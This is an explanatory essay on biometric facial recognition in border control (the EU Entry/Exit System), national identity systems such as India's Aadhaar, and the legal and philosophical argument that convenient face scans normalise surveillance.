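Police can search for an unknown suspect or victim among the registered visitors by submitting a face or fingerprints, without a name. A tourist's border photograph therefore becomes part of a gallery for retrospective facial recognition. Europe built this police search into the border system from the start. The regulation's full title includes law enforcement access, and legislators debated it in advance, so it isn't function creep in the strict sense. As a safeguard, officers must justify each search. This rules out casual checks on everyone, but a search for one suspect still covers every registered visitor.

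Visitors who refuse to give biometrics cannot enter, and they have no manual alternative like the one Americans have at the US border.

### The queues of 2026

The EU began phasing in its Entry/Exit System in October 2025. Countries had to register 10% of eligible arrivals at first and 35% from 9 January 2026, according to Newswav's *EU’s Entry/Exit System rollout delayed until September*. Even at those levels, Lisbon airport had to suspend the system because of delays.

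All 29 countries were due to use the system at every crossing from 10 April. The Commission allowed them to suspend it for 90 days, with a possible 60 more to cover the summer. Newswav described this as a delay until September, but Biometric Update's *EU countries allowed temporary suspension of EES after rollout complete in April* reports that a Commission spokesman had insisted before the April deadline that the introduction would end on schedule. Both descriptions are partly true, because the legal deadline passed in April but border guards could still switch the system off.

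In June, Stefan Schulte, president of the airports' association ACI Europe, said that passengers were waiting for hours and missing flights, and warned of a "complete collapse" (Ingham, 2026, *Stop pretending the EU's new border system works, airports chief tells politicians*). Lilley (2026) reported in *European airports urge EES suspension as delays hit five hours* that some queues had reached five hours by early July. Euronews (2026) reported in *Entry-Exit System could be a nightmare for Europe's summer travellers* that airlines had asked for the right to suspend checks throughout July and August.

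The EU refused a general suspension of the EES but acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry, 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*). Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, reported in August that authorities at individual crossings repeatedly turned the system off when passenger numbers overwhelmed them, and collected no biometrics from passengers who crossed while it was off.

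The legal option to pause the checks was to end on 6 September. Travel Extra's *No more opt-outs for airport queues* reported that Frontex, the EU's border agency, had ruled out a renewal. Nine countries asked for one anyway. Vreme lists them as Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland, and notes that their joint letter supported the system itself.

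On the first day after the flexibility rules expired, passengers waited 150 minutes in Prague and 41 minutes in Paris (Corry, 2026, *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*). A week later, officials informally allowed nine countries to delay full biometric checks indefinitely (Liang, 2026, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*). In October, airlines and airports proposed six reforms to the system, including simpler biometric checks and more registration before travel (Liang, 2026, *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*).

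### When a face check saves time

Corry reports that the time to process each passenger rose from 20 seconds to 90. Such an increase can make queues much longer. Suppose 100 visitors reach one officer's booth every hour. At 20 seconds each, the officer can handle 180 people an hour and easily keeps up, but at 90 seconds she can handle only 40, so the queue grows by 60 people every hour. After three hours, someone joining the queue would wait four and a half hours.

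A computer can compare two faces in a moment, so the algorithm is unlikely to be the main cause of delays. The slow part is creating the record, when visitors have to work out how to use a kiosk, give fingerprints and pose for a camera. Some of the delay should fade as more visitors are already registered. But many tourists visit Europe only once every several years, and their records will have expired before they return. Suspending the checks also postpones part of the work, because anyone who passes through unregistered must register on a later trip.

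Since September 2024, Singapore residents have been able to enter and leave through Changi Airport without presenting a passport, and foreign visitors have been able to leave without presenting one. Cameras compare the traveller's face and irises with records that the immigration authority already holds. The authority reported that this cut the average clearance time from 25 seconds to 10. Passengers must still carry their passports because they will need them at their destination. Singapore advertises the gates as a convenience, but visitors have to give their biometrics when they arrive, so they can't really choose whether the authority holds them.

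Results in the United States fall between these cases. At arrivals, a face scan replaces the passport scan and often fingerprinting, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expects travellers to save time. Cruise ships using face checks finish unloading passengers about 75 minutes sooner. At departures, the photograph can be an extra step, and DHS expects travellers to lose a little time. Using its lower discount rate, DHS estimates that the programme will cost about $1.3 billion and save $578 million from 2017 to 2029. It justifies the difference by citing security benefits, which it could not quantify.

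A face check saves time when it replaces a slower step and the reference picture has already been collected. It adds time when it is a new check or when staff must collect reference pictures at the desk. Calling face recognition quick leaves out the time spent on enrolment, which happens at home for stadium fans and at the passport office for the American border.

The European delays also complicate the argument that convenience leads people to accept face recognition. Visitors to Europe gave their faces and fingerprints during one of the least convenient summers at airports in memory, because they would otherwise have had to go home. Governments did not need to offer shorter queues to persuade them. A shortage of capacity and complaints from airlines and airports slowed the collection of biometrics.

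### Travel apps and the choice not to use them

The EU hopes to move some border checks to travellers' phones. On 1 December 2026, its negotiators reached a provisional agreement on an app called EU Digital Travel (Council of the EU, *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier*, 2026). *EU agrees on app for voluntary advance travel checks with facial recognition* (Monroy, 2026) explains how it should work. The user holds her passport to her phone, which reads the chip, and then takes a picture of her face. The system checks that the passport is genuine and that her face matches the photograph on the chip. She sends the result to the country she is visiting, whose border authority can carry out its other checks before she lands. At the border, an officer only has to confirm that she is the person who sent it.

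The design uses one-to-one verification, which doesn't take place entirely on the phone because a draft of the law published by the Council of the EU assigns the face comparison to a central validation service. Border authorities must delete the advance data within 12 hours of the crossing, or within 24 hours of the planned date if the traveller never arrives. The Commission originally wanted fingerprints as well, but the negotiators dropped them.

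The EU's digital travel app will be free and open to anyone aged 16 or over with a biometric passport, including EU citizens. Users will still have to carry their passports. The EU is aiming for 2030 and expects to spend almost €50 million on development, plus €2 million from each member state. Sweden already accepts an earlier app, Travel to Europe, with similar functions, according to Biometric Update's *EU establishing legal foundation for digital travel app and credentials*.

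The European Parliament stresses that people who don't use the app should suffer no disadvantage. An EU citizen can have a real choice about using it, but a visitor from outside the EU can choose only how to submit her data, because the Entry/Exit System still requires her face and keeps her record for three years. The 12-hour limit applies to the copy she sent in advance. According to CDE Almería's *Council adopts position on new EU digital travel application law*, the Council's negotiating position would also let travellers use the app to apply for visas and for ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa.

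India has had a voluntary app of this kind, Digi Yatra, since December 2022, and it had spread to 24 airports by 2024. Passengers on domestic flights normally show a ticket and an identity document to enter the terminal. With Digi Yatra, a passenger verifies her identity once, usually through the national identity system, and stores the credential and a selfie on her phone. Before each flight, she sends them to the departure airport with her boarding pass. Cameras then recognise her at the terminal door, at security and at the boarding gate. The airport is supposed to delete her data within 24 hours of departure.

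As designed, the scheme protects passengers well, since they opt in and the lasting copy stays on their own phones. A foundation owned by airport companies and the state's airport authority runs it, and officials have repeatedly described it as optional. In early 2024, however, passengers complained that staff at terminal entrances had photographed and enrolled them without explaining what the picture was for. Someone hurrying to catch a plane is unlikely to argue with a uniformed employee who points at a camera, so whether she has a choice depends on that employee and on whether the lane without a camera is open and moving.

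## How do national identity systems use face authentication?

Digi Yatra can usually verify a new passenger through her phone because the Indian state already holds her photograph in Aadhaar, the national identity system. Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number and stores their face, fingerprints and irises under it. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the system. About 1.34 billion people had a live number in March 2026, according to Construction World's *UIDAI Strengthens Aadhaar Authentication And Infrastructure*. Pensioners now use Aadhaar face checks to prove they are alive, and medical colleges use them to record attendance. Two public recruitment bodies may use them to stop candidates from sending someone else to sit an exam.

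### From a phone to the central database

Indian pensioners must prove once a year that they are alive. To do this by face, a pensioner opens an app on her phone, enters her Aadhaar number and agrees to the check. UIDAI's software takes her picture, and may prompt her to blink or move her head to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. The software encrypts the picture, and the pension service sends it with her number to a licensed intermediary called an authentication service agency. The agency forwards the request over a secure line to UIDAI's Central Identities Data Repository, which compares the picture with the photograph stored under her number and returns the result by the same route.

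UIDAI's public guidance, *Authentication*, correctly stresses that face authentication is one-to-one matching. Unlike a passport gate, however, the system draws its reference photographs from one permanent central gallery. UIDAI also runs a one-to-many search of its whole collection at enrolment, mainly on fingerprints and irises, to stop anyone registering twice.

UIDAI treats face authentication as switched on by default because everyone gave a photograph at enrolment, so nobody had to sign up for it. UIDAI's *Launch of Face Authentication* (2022) opened the method to every organisation that could already request fingerprint or iris checks. Someone who enrolled in 2012 supplied a portrait for her record, and ten years later UIDAI made it a means of authentication without needing anything new from her. As with American passport photographs, the existing gallery made the new use easy to add.

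Aadhaar's basic authentication service returns only a yes or no, according to ePramaan's *What is Aadhaar authentication?*, a government guide. Banks and phone companies often want more, so UIDAI offers a second service, e-KYC (for "know your customer"), which also returns details such as the person's name, address and photograph. UIDAI's rules forbid organisations to keep "core biometric information", but the Aadhaar Act's definition of that term names fingerprints and irises, not the photograph. A bank may keep the photograph in encrypted storage. Private companies can therefore build up collections of photographs copied from the central gallery.

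In September 2026 UIDAI released a software kit that changes part of this route, though press accounts differ on which part. *UIDAI expands Aadhaar face authentication with native SDK, developer sandbox* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that users can complete the check within a single app. *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (Business Today, 2026) described banks and businesses running authentication locally, and *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that they run it on their own servers. UIDAI's guidance, updated in October, still describes a match against the central repository. Probably only the capture software has moved, and the photographs remain in the repository.

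### How fast the use of faces has grown

UIDAI publishes counts of face authentications through PIB, the Indian government's press office.

| Month | Face authentications |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10.6 million |
| July 2024 | 57.7 million |
| November 2024 | 120.4 million |
| July 2025 | 193.6 million |
| November 2025 | 282.9 million |

Monthly Aadhaar face authentications rose about 27-fold in two and a half years, based on the earliest figure, from Outlook Business' *Aadhaar-Based Face Authentication Transactions Cross 10.6 Million In May*, and the latest, from PIB's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025). A crore is ten million. PIB (2025) put the total number of face checks for the financial year that ended in March 2025 at close to 1.02 billion, more than three-quarters of all face checks since the launch.

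Faces still accounted for only about 12% of Aadhaar authentications in November 2025, with fingerprints, irises, one-time passwords and personal details making up the rest. The share is much higher for pensioners' digital life certificates. IANS's *Govt records 25.8 pc rise in digital life certificates* (2026) reported that pensioners produced 14.9 million of these by face between April and November 2026, or 77% of the total, up from 60% a year earlier.

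These figures count checks, so one person can be counted many times. A doctor can add hundreds a year because her college chose to take attendance by face. The growth therefore shows how many organisations have adopted face checks and how often they run them, but it is much weaker evidence that Indians prefer them.

### Which organisations may ask

Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 originally let private bodies use Aadhaar to establish a person's identity. UIDAI planned to introduce face checks on 15 September 2018, beginning with phone companies, according to The Quint.

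Eleven days after that date, the Supreme Court ruled on the whole system. It upheld Aadhaar for welfare benefits by four votes to one, but struck down the part of section 57 that let companies and individuals seek authentication. It also barred keeping authentication data for more than six months, according to the state auditor's report, *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*. The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the entire Act.

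Private access then returned in stages. In 2019 Parliament changed the law so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar for customers who agreed. On 31 January 2025 the government amended rules from 2020 to admit other private entities. PIB (2025) named e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health among the fields that would benefit. ID Tech Wire's *India expands Aadhaar authentication access to private sector under new rules* explains that a company needs approval from the relevant ministry and from UIDAI.

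The Hitavada's *Government amends Aadhaar Act* (2025) reported the new rules alongside the court's finding that section 57 was "susceptible to misuse". The rules are narrower than section 57 because each company has to propose a purpose, which officials can refuse. But the permitted purposes include innovation and ease of living, and almost any business could probably claim one of them.

A growing number of organizations use Aadhaar. UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said in September 2026 that more than 600 did, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). They include ministries, banks, insurers and phone companies. UIDAI admitted Starlink, the satellite internet company, in August 2025.

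Hotels and event venues can instead use offline verification, in which the customer shares signed details from her phone and the venue does not contact UIDAI at the time. Vinod Kothari Consultants' *A New Way to Verify Aadhaar Offline* explains that UIDAI changed the rules in December 2025 to allow face matching in offline verification. The Pioneer's *Aadhaar App crosses 3.1 crore downloads in 5 months of launch* (2026) lists hotel check-in, hospital admission, event entry and identity checks on gig workers among the new app's uses. A stadium in India could therefore check faces against government-issued pictures without building its own gallery.

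UIDAI describes face authentication as based on consent, but how much that means depends on the consequences of refusing. According to a notice from the Department of Personnel and Training (2025), the National Recruitment Agency may authenticate job applicants only on a voluntary basis. By contrast, the government announced that customers would need Aadhaar biometric authentication for subsidised cooking gas from 1 October 2026. In *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, Burt (2026) treats the change as ending any real choice for those households.

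Holders can lock their biometrics so that no organisation can use their face, fingerprints or irises. This helps protect them against fraud, but they need a registered mobile number to set the lock and have to unlock the data whenever a service requires a biometric check.

### What each check leaves behind

A face check creates records in three places. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Authentication and Offline Verification Regulations 2021* (2021) sets out what each party keeps:

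| Who keeps the record | What it contains | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| UIDAI | The request, including the encrypted biometric packet, and the response, but not the purpose | Six months |
| The intermediary | Which organisation asked, and technical details of the request and response, without the Aadhaar number or biometrics | Two years, then five in an archive |
| The organisation that asked | Details of the request and response, the purpose it gave and the person's consent, without the biometrics | Two years, then at least five in an archive |

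The six-month limit applies to UIDAI's copy, but the organisation that requested the check can keep its own log for seven years or more.

UIDAI lets people see their own authentication history for the past six months. Each entry gives the date and time, the method, the result and the name of the organisation. UIDAI does not record why the organisation asked, which the government presents as a protection, but a reader can often infer the reason from the name. For example, a woman's history might show a medical college at nine each weekday morning, a bank in another city one Friday and a cancer hospital four times in the following month. Without any footage of her, a reader would know where she works, roughly when she travelled and that she or someone close to her may be ill. The history also includes failed checks, so it would show services that turned her away.

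An authentication record is tied to a name from the start, whereas camera footage needs a face search to produce one, and the search may be wrong. But authentication records cover far fewer moments than footage does. In September 2026 Aadhaar handled about 100 million checks a day by all methods, or a little over two a month per holder. UIDAI is preparing for as many as 300 million a day, or nearly seven a month per holder. Use varies widely, from people who clock in at work through Aadhaar and leave a record daily to people who rarely claim a benefit and leave almost none.

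The law restricts who may assemble such a picture. Organisations cannot look up a person's history with other organisations, and UIDAI gives some of them a different token for each organisation instead of the Aadhaar number, which makes their logs harder to join. A High Court judge can order disclosure, and a senior official can authorise it under the Act's separate exception for national security. These protections hinder casual snooping, but they would do less against a government that wanted the records and could authorise its own access.

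A fingerprint or a one-time password leaves the same kind of entry, but face checks are easier to run. A fingerprint check needs a scanner, whereas a face check works on any entry-level smartphone, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Use of Aadhaar-Based Face Authentication in National Examinations* (2025). This lets employers who would never have bought scanners check their staff with a phone.

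India also runs a very large system with a different design, in which the user's own phone checks their face or fingerprint, so no central face gallery is needed. Users of its instant payment network, UPI, approved more than 611 million payments this way in June 2026, according to IANS's *Biometric authentication-based UPI transactions cross 600 million in June* (2026). The banks still record every payment.

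### What people gain, and what a failed match costs

Many poor Indians had no reliable proof of identity before Aadhaar. The consultancy Dalberg surveyed more than 167,000 people in 2019 and found that Aadhaar was the first identity document for 8% of them. About half had used it to get some service for the first time. A pensioner who can prove from home that she is alive avoids a trip to a bank or government office, which matters most to people who are frail or live far away.

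Face checks also help people for whom fingerprint checks failed. Age and manual labour wear down fingerprints, and India's government told Parliament that UIDAI promotes face and iris checks for people with this problem. Some of the most damaging evidence about Aadhaar concerns fingerprints, and applying it to faces without adjustment would be a mistake.

Two large randomised experiments by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar show that the effects of biometric checks depend heavily on the rules around them. In Andhra Pradesh they studied fingerprint smartcards for pensions and for wages from the rural jobs scheme. Payments became faster and more predictable, less money went missing and access did not decline. Officials could still pay people who had no card or could not authenticate.

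The same researchers studied Aadhaar checks for subsidised food in Jharkhand, in a trial that covered 15 million people. The checks alone did not reduce theft. They slightly raised the cost of collecting food, and people who had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand received about 10% less. The state later used the transaction records to work out how much grain each shopkeeper should still have, and cut new deliveries accordingly. Theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that reached genuine recipients, because shopkeepers passed on part of the cut.

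Averages hide how severe some cases are. In September 2017, an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand after officials cancelled her family's ration card, reportedly because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said Santoshi had starved, while the state government blamed malaria. Dalberg found that 0.8% of people had lost a major service for reasons connected with Aadhaar, which in a country of India's size means millions of people.

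Good evidence on face checks is scarcer. Since July 2025 India has required a face check before childcare centres hand out take-home food to pregnant women, new mothers and the families of small children. Workers at the centres have complained of failed matches, weak signals and phones too old for the app, but their complaints don't show how many families went without food. If 1% of the face checks in November 2025 had failed for genuine users, there would have been 2.8 million failures that month, though many people would have succeeded at the next attempt.

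Under the Aadhaar Act and UIDAI's guidance, officials may not deny benefits to an eligible person who cannot authenticate and must offer another means of identification. This protection works only if the shopkeeper or clerk knows about the alternative and is willing to use it. A clerk who fears being accused of fraud has a reason to insist on the match.

### How other countries have designed theirs

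Other governments have made different choices about where the face is stored and who learns of each check.

| System | Central face gallery | Is it compulsory? | Use by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Aadhaar | Yes | Formally voluntary for many purposes, but necessary in practice for many benefits | Banks, phone companies and other approved firms; venues through the app |
| Singapore, Singpass | Yes, from identity documents | The identity card is compulsory; Singpass is optional but nearly universal | Banks and many other firms |
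| China, online identity | Yes, from identity cards | The identity card is compulsory; the online identity is voluntary | Websites and apps; phone companies run their own face checks |
| Mexico, biometric population code | Yes, under construction | The law calls it compulsory, but officials have said that nobody must enrol | Companies must accept it as identification |
| European Union, digital wallet | None at EU level | Voluntary | Banks, phone companies and others must accept it from late 2027 |

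Singapore's design is the closest to India's. Singpass, the account that residents use for public services online, has offered face verification since 2020. The government compares a live scan with the photograph it already holds, then sends the bank or other firm the result but not the picture. In 2024 the major banks began adding this check when customers set up the digital token that approves their payments, because fraudsters had been tricking people into revealing their passwords. The central gallery has a definite benefit here, since a thief with a stolen password would still need to match the customer's face.

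China's online identity service, which came under national rules in July 2025, hides users' identities from companies. A person registers with an identity card and a face scan, and receives a code that she can give to a website in place of her name and card number. The website then stores less personal data that a hacker could steal. But the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, helps run the platform that confirms the codes. This moves knowledge of who uses which service from many companies to the state. Around six million people had signed up by May 2025, a tiny share of the population, so the service was still far from compulsory in practice.

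Under a law of July 2025, Mexico added a photograph and fingerprints to its existing population code. Legislators tied the change to the search for the country's more than 100,000 missing people, and authorised a platform that links the code to other official databases. Identifying an unnamed body requires a one-to-many search, because there is no name to check. Families of the missing have a strong claim to such a tool. But this purpose also means that Mexico is building its gallery for searching from the outset, whereas India's officially serves only one-to-one checks. In other countries, police searches of identity photographs began with collections like India's.

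The EU requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The user keeps her credentials on her phone and shows only the part that a service needs, such as proof that she is over 18. The wallet does not abolish the central collections of passport or identity card photographs that some member states hold. The law forbids the wallet's provider to collect more information about its use than running the wallet requires, and the bodies that issue credentials must not be able to track where people present them. The wallet keeps a list of past transactions for the user. A shop or bank can still record its own dealings with her, but no central authority should receive a record each time she proves who she is.

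## Why might convenient uses lead people to accept surveillance?

A phone that stores its owner's face template only on the device adds nothing to any gallery, so the infrastructure argument hardly applies to it. The acceptance argument might still apply, because it concerns habits. Someone who shows her face to a phone, a turnstile and a passport gate every week may come to see a face scan as an ordinary request, wherever the templates are stored.

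The main source for this argument is *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article by law professor Woodrow Hartzog, philosopher Evan Selinger and computer scientist Johanna Gunawan. They argue that American privacy law overlooks small losses of privacy, and that these losses gradually change what people will put up with.

### Nicks and chops

On this account, privacy is a matter of degree, and people have more of it when others know less about them and make less use of that knowledge. A "nick" is a use of technology that reduces privacy but carries little risk of immediate harm. A "chop" reduces privacy enough to create a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. The names allude to death by a thousand cuts.

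Hartzog and colleagues tell them apart by asking how much cheaper a technology makes it to watch people, how far it departs from existing norms, how much power it gives the watchers and how many people it affects. If the answer to any of these is "not much", the technology may be a nick, even if the other answers are "a lot". They offer the questions as rules of thumb. The test is loose, since a grossly intrusive app with five users could count as a nick.

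Their example of a chop is Clearview AI, which copied about three billion pictures from the internet and let police search them by face. When the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, people learned that an officer might be able to identify a stranger from a photograph. Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras are a harder case. They make it cheap to film a street, and Amazon has worked closely with the police, but the cameras spread gradually among people already used to security cameras. The authors think this slow pace is why they caused so little shock.

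Facial recognition can harm some people much more than others. Most shoppers lose little when a camera scans them at the door, but a shopper wrongly matched with a thief may lose a great deal. If such harms fall mainly on minorities, most people can truthfully say that the cameras have never troubled them.

### The steps of the argument

The argument has five premises, which need different kinds of support.

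| Premise | Kind of claim | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Each everyday use seems harmless | Empirical | People agreed to it, so there is nothing to complain of |
| Repeated exposure changes what people expect | Empirical | People can tell one use from another, and resignation is not approval |
| The law sets its limits by what people expect | Legal, and different in each country | Courts restore protection that technology has eroded |
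| Each step therefore makes the next one easier | Empirical | A clear legal line can stop the slide |
| People would have refused the end result at the start | Partly empirical, partly moral | The benefits may justify a change of mind |

This is a slippery slope argument. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson, quoted in the paper, describes how such arguments usually go when civil liberties are at stake. People see the current situation as normal and don't mind one small restriction. Once they are used to it, they accept another, and they end up tolerating a set of restrictions they would have rejected if asked to accept them all at once.

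Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that many slippery slope arguments are fallacies. They accept that a sound one must name the mechanisms that push society down the slope and explain why nothing is likely to stop them in time. They present their own argument as a forecast of a likely outcome that people could still prevent.

A forecast that convenient uses of facial recognition will lead to mass surveillance depends on every step in between happening. Suppose there are five steps, and each has a 90% chance of following once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five happening is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If each step has a 70% chance, the total falls to about 17%. A defender of the forecast would reply that the chances rise along the way, because each step weakens resistance to the next.

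Anyone who predicts that convenient uses of facial recognition will lead to widespread surveillance must also show that such surveillance is more likely with those uses than without them. Clearview built its database without data from stadium gates, so part of the danger exists whether or not fans enrol.

The sociologist Gary Marx offers one reason why early steps meet little resistance. He describes a "softening" of surveillance, which becomes less visible and less directly coercive, often because it is built into another activity. Baseball's face lanes, which fans walk through without stopping, fit this description well. Europe's new border system does not fit it at all, because travelers can't overlook a kiosk that takes their fingerprints after a long queue. If softening reduces resistance, the European system should do less than the baseball lanes to make people comfortable with face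 scans, even though it collects more data.

### What small losses add up to

Hartzog and Selinger call what people lose "obscurity", the protection they have when information about them is hard to obtain or understand. A woman crossing a city square is visible to everyone there, but few of them know who she is, and finding out would take more effort than it is worth. Hartzog and colleagues compare this effort to a dial. As finding somebody takes less effort, more people will look.

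The legal scholar Harry Surden argues that practical barriers often prevent what a law would otherwise have to forbid. Nobody needed a rule against identifying strangers by their faces, because people can remember only a limited number of faces and no machine could do better. Legislators had no reason to notice this protection, so when software removed it, there was no law to take its place.

The philosopher Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, distinguishes obscurity from privacy as people usually understand it. People who march in public can't expect to do so in secret, but a camera with face recognition can list them, while an ordinary camera shows only how many marched. Kaplan also argues that combined records of harmless errands could reveal a person's temperament and habits. Employers might use such a profile to reject her, and others might use it to manipulate her.

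Obscurity also has drawbacks. Northeastern University's *Introduction to Identification Technologies* points out that obscurity makes it hard for police to find a suspect from a security camera's picture. Anyone who defends it therefore has to accept that some offenders will benefit.

A single face-scanning gate takes away little of a person's obscurity. A baseball club already knows from the ticket that a season-ticket holder came to the game, so the face scan adds little. American law gives her few grounds for complaint, because courts generally look for a definite injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people suing in federal court must show a concrete harm of a kind that courts have traditionally recognised, even where Congress has given them a right to sue. Feeling uneasy about a face scan is unlikely to meet that standard.

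### Why the authors reject consent

The fan agreed to the scan, but Selinger and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that nobody can give valid consent to facial surveillance. They make separate points about the person who consents and about everybody else.

The person who consents can't judge the risk. *Privacy Nicks* discusses conditions for meaningful consent set out by Hartzog and the legal scholar Neil Richards: requests should be rare, the possible harm should be vivid, and people should have a reason to take each request seriously. Enrolment for a face ticket does badly on all three. The request arrives in an app, like dozens of others. The harm, perhaps a search that some other organisation runs years later, is hard to picture. And since one more enrolment adds almost nothing to the total risk, the person has little reason to take the request seriously.

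Even a well-informed fan can consent only for herself. Her choice gives the club more reason to run the face recognition lane and leaves fewer people in the ordinary one, which the club may then close. The legal scholar Nancy Kim holds that when comparable interests in autonomy conflict, the interest shared by all members of a society should prevail over one person's. A majority could accept face recognition because it suits them, while a minority bears most of the errors and the police attention.

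An operator could answer much of the objection about risk by explaining plainly what it keeps and deleting it quickly. The objection about other people is harder to answer, but on its own it would also rule out consent to many ordinary choices. Nearly every popular choice narrows the options of people who choose differently. Smartphones have done this to people without them, yet few would conclude that nobody can validly consent to owning one. The objection therefore needs evidence that the shared harm of face recognition is unusually serious. Selinger and Hartzog are sceptical of every use of the technology, including verification, so they need that evidence even for a phone that recognises only its owner.

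### The hard case of Face ID

Apple introduced Face ID in 2017 as a way to unlock the iPhone X. The phone encrypts its owner's face template and stores it locally, so Apple holds no list of names and faces that a company or government could search. Hartzog and colleagues praise the design and call its first release "barely a privacy encroachment at all". They had classed it as a nick in a March 2023 draft, which suggests that Face ID is hard to classify.

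The authors worry that millions of people got used to having their faces scanned many times a day after Apple made Face ID standard on later iPhones. They recognise that verifying one person is technically different from searching for a face among many, but they write that familiarity with verification "might psychologically predispose people" to welcome identification. They blame the accumulation of such features across the industry, not Apple alone.

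Their four questions distinguish Face ID from a central gallery of ticket holders, such as the one Major League Baseball uses for its entry lanes.

| Question | Face ID at its launch | A stadium's face gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make watching people cheaper? | Hardly, though an officer can hold a seized phone up to its owner's face | Yes, for anyone who can search the gallery |
| Does it break with existing norms? | Little, since other devices already had similar features | Somewhat, since a ticket used to be enough |
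| Does it give power to watchers? | Very little | Some, and more if the operator adds a watchlist or shares access |
| How many people does it affect? | Buyers of one new phone | Everyone who enrols, and perhaps those walking beside them |

The stadium gallery gives an operator something to search and also accustoms fans to being scanned. Face ID only accustoms people to being scanned, which makes it the clearest test of the acceptance argument. If habit is the danger, good engineering does not remove it and could make it worse, because people get used to a scan more readily when they trust the company behind it. According to Biometric Update's *Are we normalizing ourselves into a capitalist surveillance state?*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz asked whether Apple was using its comparatively good reputation for security to normalise biometrics.

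According to the same article, some people who accept these scans on a phone would refuse them if a car dealer asked. They may therefore trust the phone rather than face scans in general. Face ID could even raise people's standards, since those who know that a phone can recognise them without a central database may ask why a stadium needs one. It is unclear from Face ID's design whether it makes people more or less willing to accept surveillance overall.

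### Does exposure change what people expect?

Hartzog and colleagues draw on several findings from psychology. In research on the "mere exposure effect", people came to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe suggest that people's sense of what is normal depends on both how common something is and how good they think it is, so something may seem more acceptable simply because it is more common. People who dislike a service but feel unable to leave it can also ease their discomfort by rationalising that privacy is already dead or never mattered much.

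The authors infer from this that people may stop noticing routine surveillance, or may come to view it favourably. The first effect is easy to believe of security cameras. Their argument depends more on the second, but they admit that researchers have not yet established whether it exists, how common it is, or whether it carries over from one setting to another. The ideal studies would follow the same people for years, but the authors do not want lawmakers to wait for the results, because the change might have gone too far by then.

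They also cite studies in which people who were more familiar with a technology were more willing to accept it. This is weak support, since people who like facial recognition are also more likely to use it. Showing that use came before approval would require a comparison over time or an experiment.

A critic can reply that people distinguish between uses. Someone may happily unlock her phone with her face but object to a camera that follows her through town. Kugler (2023), in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, found that Americans hold nuanced views about government uses. Surveys test more directly whether people make such distinctions. But a distinction people make today may fade. For example, summer camps use face recognition to find each child in the photographs they send to parents. This adds little risk, because parents already expect staff to watch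 the children closely. Yet a parent used to it at camp may see no reason to object when a school proposes the same thing.

The history of camera glasses gives this reply some support. People ridiculed Google Glass and complained about privacy after its introduction in 2013, while later glasses from Meta and Ray-Ban attracted more enthusiasm than alarm. The authors read this as a shift in norms, and it may be one. But the later glasses were also cheaper and looked like ordinary glasses, so comparing the two receptions doesn't show how much habit mattered.

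Refusal can spread by example too. A writer in The Nation (2025) described watching the man in front of her decline the face scan at an American airport checkpoint. The officer just scanned his boarding pass, and she and her partner then did the same as him and declined. This is one anecdote, and refusals at the border are rare, but it suggests that some travellers comply because they have never seen anyone refuse, and their habits might change quickly.

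### Resignation and approval

Another objection is that people can stop resisting surveillance without coming to approve of it. A tourist who gives her fingerprints at a European airport may dislike it as much on her fifth visit as on her first, but she complies because she would otherwise be refused entry.

The authors largely accept this. They write that getting used to being watched makes people resigned to it, and their argument doesn't require people to approve. If a court asks whether people expect to be scanned, a resigned person and an enthusiastic one will both say yes.

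The difference between resignation and approval matters more in politics. Resigned people may support a ban as soon as one is proposed, whereas people who like the technology will oppose it. A government therefore can't infer much about how people would vote from a low rate of complaint. If the acceptance argument relies on resignation alone, it gives reason to expect weak resistance in daily life and in court, but much less reason to expect voters to choose more surveillance.

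### Do courts follow expectations?

The premise about law fits the United States best. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) judges have asked whether the government violated a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Hartzog and colleagues call this test self-eroding, because what people expect depends partly on how much surveillance there already is. The legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam made the same point in 1974 by imagining a government that abolished everyone's expectation of privacy by announcing on television every half-hour that it was watching them all.

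In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had pointed a thermal camera at a house to look for heat from marijuana lamps. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search, partly because such cameras were not "in general public use". Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that this made the rule somewhat perverse, because its protection would disappear as the equipment spread and the threat to privacy grew. If a court applied the same reasoning to faces, every stadium and shop with face recognition would make it a little harder to argue that police need a warrant to use it, even if fans and shoppers did not change their minds about the police.

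Orin Kerr, a law professor, gives a more hopeful account, which he calls equilibrium adjustment. He argues that when a new technology significantly expands police power, courts strengthen Fourth Amendment protection to restore the earlier balance, and that they weaken it when technology makes crimes harder to detect. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) fits his theory. Mobile phone location records had given police a cheap way to trace almost everyone's past movements, and the Supreme Court extended the Amendment's protection to them.

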